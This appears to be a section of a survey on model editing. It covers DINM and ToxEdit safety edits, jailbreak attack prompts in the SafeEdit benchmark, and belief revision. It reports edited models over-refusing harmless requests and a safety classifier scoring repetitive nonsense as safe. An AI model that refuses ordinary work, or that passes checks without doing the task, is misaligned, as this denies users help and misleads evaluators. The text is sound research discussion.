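Some researchers have used editing to change dispositions deliberately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, tried to make models refuse harmful requests after training on just one example. Their editor, DINM, works in three steps:

1. Run a safe and an unsafe response to the same harmful request through the model, and find the layer where their internal vectors are farthest apart.
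2. Train the MLP output matrix in that layer for ten steps to produce the safe response.
3. During this training, use a KL penalty to keep the model's answer to a harmless question the same.

DINM also adds a sentence to every prompt, asking the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The researchers tested DINM on SafeEdit, a dataset they built from 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts. Each attack prompt wraps a question in text meant to get around refusals.

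The table shows the percentage of model responses that were safe, averaged over five tests. The tests include the edited request and versions of it with a different question, a different attack prompt, or both.

| Version | Llama-2-7B chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Added sentence, no edit | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Edit, no added sentence | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Full DINM | 88.6 | 96.6 |
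| DINM without the KL penalty | 90.0 | 97.4 |
| DINM at a different layer | 80.3 | 67.9 |

The added sentence alone achieved about half of DINM's total gain on both models, without changing any weights. The edit was still effective without the sentence.

The KL penalty made almost no difference. Without it, both models were slightly safer, and trivia accuracy was 1.4 points higher on Llama 2 and 1.5 points lower on Mistral. A penalty based on one harmless question probably covers too little to protect a model's behavior in general.

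DINM's gains carried over to other kinds of harm. After an edit using an example of offensive content, Llama 2 responded safely to at least 73% of attacks in each of the other eight categories, such as physical harm and privacy. These attacks had all worked on the unedited model. Developers would want this breadth in a safety edit, but it also means that training one matrix on one response can change a disposition broadly, which is a concern for anyone who wants edits to stay local.

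Edits to moral judgments can spread in a similar way. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) adapted ROME and other editors by treating a moral scenario as the subject and the model's behavior as the answer to change. Their stated objective requires all behavior outside the edited scenarios to stay the same, but they report that edits can also shift a model's moral choices more widely, toward either kindness or harm. They present this as a useful ability, although it is a failure of locality under their own objective.

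### Whether the disposition changed

Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases toxicity from the model, while ordinary safety training bypasses it. As evidence, they report that a toxicity detector rated the edited matrix 2.72% less toxic, and that the vectors entering the matrix didn't change. The second result doesn't support their claim, because DINM freezes everything before that matrix, so the vectors couldn't have changed for the same text. The 2.72% reduction also seems small compared with the change in behavior.

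On Mistral, DINM always chose the last of the 32 layers. Internal vectors usually grow as they pass through a model, so the largest distance may fall near the end regardless of topic. Editing only the last layer leaves every earlier layer processing a harmful request exactly as before and changes only the final step toward choosing a word. Once the model has written "I'm sorry", all its layers process those words and may continue the refusal. The edit therefore seems to change how an answer begins more than how the model processes the request.

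The choice of layer mattered in the tests. Editing Mistral's layer 15 or 31 gave safe responses about 77% of the time, compared with 96.6% for layer 32. But layer 31 was hardly better than layer 15, so safety didn't improve steadily as the edited layer got closer to the supposed toxic region. Better settings for the other layers might narrow the gap, as they did for the attention heads in the truthfulness experiments.

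A disposition should be more selective than a habit of producing certain words. A model that has become more inclined to refuse harmful requests should recognize new ones, write a coherent refusal and still help with harmless requests. Models edited with DINM often don't write coherent refusals or help with harmless requests.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, checked whether supposedly safe responses made sense. They edited six models with DINM, using 50 items from SafeEdit, and nearly eliminated unsafe responses. But Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost only repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Only Qwen2-7B avoided noticeable repetition. The safety classifier had labeled this nonsense a success, which the researchers call pseudo-detoxification.

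That test overstates the problem for Mistral because its learning rate for that model was 50 times the one in the original DINM experiments. Lower rates caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses. Dong and colleagues therefore chose settings that minimized both failures together, then made ten successive safety edits to each model. The total number of failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. Repetition increased sharply on three models, Ministral-8B became less safe, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after eight edits.

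The best evidence that DINM can change more than particular words comes from Qwen2-7B. Human annotators judged 88 of its 100 English responses unsafe before editing and 3 afterward. When the model was edited with an English request and tested with a Chinese translation, unsafe responses fell from 90 to 2. The edit must have affected something that the two languages share. That could be a broad tendency to refuse, since these tests counted unsafe and repetitive responses but not refusals of harmless requests.

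### Adding a classifier

*Adaptive Detoxification* introduced ToxEdit and tested it directly on harmless requests. ToxEdit keeps the original version of one MLP output matrix and trains a copy to make the model refuse. A simple classifier takes the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt, and the model uses the edited copy only if the classifier classifies the prompt as harmful. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

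These results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The middle column shows how similar in meaning the model's answers to harmless instructions are before and after editing, with higher scores for closer matches.

| Version | Safe responses to new attacks (%) | Harmless answers preserved | Trivia accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.0 | Not applicable | 64.8 |
| DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 63.0 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 | 62.7 |
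| ToxEdit without its classifier | 99.3 | 6.7 | 57.3 |

DINM almost destroyed the model's ability to help with ordinary requests. When asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, the edited model apologized repeatedly. Yet its trivia score fell by less than two points and was slightly higher than ToxEdit's, which shows that a standard test of general knowledge can miss damage to a disposition.

The complete ToxEdit system has a better disposition than the original model, but it relies on the classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Training taught the edited copy to refuse, but not when refusing was appropriate. The last row shows that without the classifier, the copy also changed nearly all the harmless answers.

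The classifier works because the unedited model already distinguishes the two kinds of request internally. It was most accurate when it read vectors from layers 10 to 15, where its F1 score was close to 1. This shows that the middle layers contain the information, but not that the model stores its refusals there. The classifier can be less selective on unfamiliar data. When it was trained on 1,000 prompts from other sources, ToxEdit still stopped nearly all attacks, but the score for harmless answers fell to about 65.

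Safety edits also make it harder to tell whether facts survive a change of disposition. After a DINM edit, Mistral sometimes refused harmless factual questions, including one about which city hosts the International Criminal Court. On a trivia test, such a refusal counts as wrong even if the model still has the fact. To distinguish lost knowledge from a new tendency to refuse, researchers would have to count refusals separately and check the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

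### What an edit should be allowed to change

All these tests assume that we know which outputs an edit should leave unchanged. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that it is often unclear which outputs those are. They treat editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should respond to new information, and list twelve open problems.

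An edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots doesn't specify whether both are now American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The right response to the edit also depends on the model's other beliefs. Even a simple edit can raise questions that experts would struggle to answer. For example, if biologists discover a new species and the model is edited to include the fact that it is a vertebrate, what probability should the model assign to the animal being venomous?

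To get a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, a person's school affects their probable occupation. They trained a small, 83-million-parameter language model on sentences about this world, edited individual facts in it, and compared the results with a Bayesian model that calculates how the probabilities should change.

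The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But where the edit should have changed a related fact about the same person, the model was right only 1% of the time. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer stayed the same. A locality test that treated her occupation as unrelated to her school would have counted this failure as successful preservation.

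The Bayesian standard is debatable. It predicts a person's occupation from their school alone, without using sentences that state the occupation directly. In the real world, learning that a well-known producer went to a different school would rarely make anyone doubt that she was a producer. The language model tested is also tiny, and larger ones may draw more of these inferences. Still, the experiment shows that preserving old answers can conflict with revising beliefs sensibly.

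The same conflict affects dispositions. Suppose a model doesn't know that xylitol, a sweetener, is poisonous to dogs, and a developer adds this fact:

| Request | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Can my dog share my xylitol cake? | Says yes | Says no |
| How can I get my neighbor's dog to eat xylitol? | Suggests ways | Refuses |
| How can I poison my neighbor's dog? | Refuses | Refuses |

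The model's disposition to avoid helping with harm stays the same, but the new fact changes which answers follow from it. An editing method that changed only the direct statement about xylitol would leave the model giving dangerous advice. A test based on KL divergence would also penalize the first two changes, although both are improvements.

A model's answer to a request x can be written as d(x, F), where F is what the model believes and d is its disposition. An ideal edit changes F to F′ and leaves d unchanged, so the edited model's answer is d(x, F′). Most locality tests instead compare the edited model's answer with the original answer, d(x, F). Those two targets are the same when the new fact has no bearing on the request, so the usual comparison still works for clearly unrelated requests.

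For the others, researchers could estimate d(x, F′) by adding the new fact to the unedited model's prompt, then compare its answers with the edited model's. This standard is imperfect because models miss many consequences of facts in their prompts, and added text can weaken refusals. But it would avoid treating every changed judgment as damage.

Keeping dispositions intact wouldn't make every edit safe. If someone edited a model to treat xylitol as harmless to dogs, it might help a user feed xylitol to a neighbor's dog, even though its disposition to refuse harmful requests was unchanged. Hase and colleagues point out that standard editing tests supply new facts without a source or supporting evidence, and don't distinguish updates a model should accept from false ones it should resist.
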